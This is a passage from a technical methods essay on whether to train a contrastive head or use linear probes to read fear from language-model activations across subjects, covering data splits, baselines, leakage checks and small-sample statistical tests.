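In pattern D, the activations encode each subject's fear, but training has not produced a rule that works for new subjects. The researcher could train the nonlinear probe on 50, 100 and 150 subjects. If its score rises, more subjects may help. If it stays near 0.56, a separate probe for each subject is the better choice, provided the application always involves known subjects.

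A contrastive head cannot help with pattern E, because it receives the same activations as the probes. After checking other layers and looking for bugs, the researcher could give the text to another classifier or consider fine-tuning.

### Similarity search needs good distances

The best reply in favour of training is that these tests focus on classification, while similarity search depends on the distances between activations, which contrastive training adjusts directly. Contrastive training is also common in text search. For example, *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) trains a small contrastive adapter on top of a frozen encoder.

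Whether this justifies training depends on what the search has to match. If it only has to find sentences with the same emotional state, the difference between two sentences' linear probe scores already works as a distance, because frightened sentences score high and calm ones score low. If it should also match the cause or intensity of the fear, one score isn't enough, but a contrastive head would need training pairs that match on those too.

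A classification loss can also produce good distances. In *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020) prove that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is an upper bound on a loss that pulls items of the same class together and pushes others apart. When they used a network trained with cross-entropy to search photographs of birds, the nearest image showed the right species 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method they list. They tuned their own network carefully and took other methods' results from different set-ups, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the loss.

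*Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) found that contrastive training still did worse than supervised fine-tuning at reranking search results, even with more negatives. Reranking scores candidates and doesn't test distances between stored vectors. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) adds a contrastive term to the cross-entropy loss because cross-entropy doesn't explicitly encourage a model to separate the classes. A trial for similarity search should therefore include a classifier's hidden layer and a head trained with both losses.

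### Few labels and many pairs

A researcher may know that two sentences describe the same state without knowing which state it is, as when two witnesses describe the same person at the same moment. Thousands of such pairs could be available even when only a few sentences have labels.

The pairs can be used without training a nonlinear head. The closed-form linear solution described earlier needs only positive pairs, and a few labels can then show which end of the resulting direction means "afraid". CCS is an alternative when the pairs have opposite answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests CCS alongside a probe trained on labelled easy questions from another dataset, and uses a fully supervised probe as the ceiling. These are sensible comparisons for any method meant to save labels.

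The shortage of labelled sentences often disappears when the researcher makes pairs by swapping subjects. Labelling ten sentences and putting 200 subjects into each gives 2,000 labelled sentences. That is enough to fit a probe, but ten situations are too few to show that the probe works in other situations.

### Too many subjects to erase

Linear erasure is weak when thousands of subjects have only a few sentences each, because it relies on a mean for each subject, and a mean estimated from so few sentences is noisy.

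The closed-form linear head avoids this by pooling the differences within all positive pairs into one covariance matrix. It also doesn't require subject labels, only pairs whose subjects differ. A contrastive head has the same advantages, so training is a reasonable next step if the pooled linear solution also fails on new subjects.

### Splitting the data and choosing baselines

The trial needs test subjects that played no part in training or tuning. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning groups to training or test with a stable hash, a fixed calculation that turns a name into a number. Each subject then stays on the same side of the split when the dataset grows, whereas reshuffling at random can move subjects across it. The paper also treats confounds and leakage as separate problems. Balancing topics in its homepage data removed one confound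 but did not prevent leakage, because related versions of a page remained on both sides of the split.

For the fear grid, the test should use new sentence templates as well as new subjects. The afraid and calm versions of a sentence are almost identical, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set can teach a probe to give the wrong answer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, splitting similar pairs this way gave an accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, and keeping them together gave 0.56. The researcher should therefore divide the subjects and templates between the training and test sets before creating the contrastive pairs.

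The trial can compare the same methods as the experiment proposed earlier, all fitted to the same sentences and pairs. It should also include a probe refitted on balanced data and a classifier that uses only the text, such as one based on word count.

Published work offers further checks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares probes with prompt length, special tokens and random directions. Belinkov describes studies that fit the same probe to a randomised version of the model, since even random features can carry a lot of information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes with language models used as classifiers, which is worth doing here if running another model is practical.

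In this trial, shuffling the fear labels and repeating the whole procedure is a better check than using control tasks with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, which can't help any method with new subjects.

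### Measuring leakage and lost information

As in the proposed experiment, newly trained linear and nonlinear probes measure leakage on the held-out subjects. If fear and subject are correlated, this test should be run separately on afraid and calm sentences. Leakage is acceptable if the classifier performs equally well for every subject.

The researcher should also list the other factors the application needs, such as the intensity of fear or the difference between fear and sadness, and probe for them in both the original activations and the head's output. If the head loses a factor, the application can still read it from the original activations, but a search over the head's output can't use it.

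### Deciding with few test subjects

The success criterion should be on paper before anyone looks at the test results. One possible version, with thresholds that depend on the application, is:

- The contrastive head's average AUC over test subjects is at least 0.03 higher than that of the best baseline, which the researcher chose on separate validation subjects.
- The 95% interval for that difference is entirely above zero.
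- Leakage is below a set limit, if the application requires it.
- No other needed factor loses more than 0.02 in AUC.

The simplest analysis computes one difference per test subject, the contrastive head's score minus the baseline's, and treats these differences as the data. Suppose the differences average 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 subjects, the 95% interval for the average is about 0.01 to 0.07, so the head passes the first two conditions. With 15 subjects, the interval is about −0.02 to 0.10, so the head fails the second.

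Other standard methods need care when there are few subjects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for similar results within a group. But in the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that confidence intervals based on these errors are too narrow for small datasets. Of the methods they tested on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

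*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) shows that the relative bias in the usual variance estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the number of groups, so adding more sentences per subject doesn't remove it. Their correction reduces the bias further, but it can produce a negative variance when very few groups receive a treatment. MacKinnon and colleagues favour the wild cluster bootstrap and a jackknife that leaves out one group at a time. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the bootstrap's known guarantees for a small number of groups require the groups to be quite similar.

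With only five subjects, a two-sided sign-flip test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the contrastive head does better on all five. If the two methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each subject's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can therefore flip the signs in every possible way and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five subjects allow 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

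None of these intervals includes the variation from retraining, because every test subject's score depends on the same trained head. To measure that variation, the researcher should repeat the training with several random seeds and different selections of training subjects. If the head misses the criterion, the researcher should use the best baseline. If the researcher adjusted the temperature or the pairs until the head passed on the same test subjects, those subjects would become tuning data, so a second attempt needs new test subjects.
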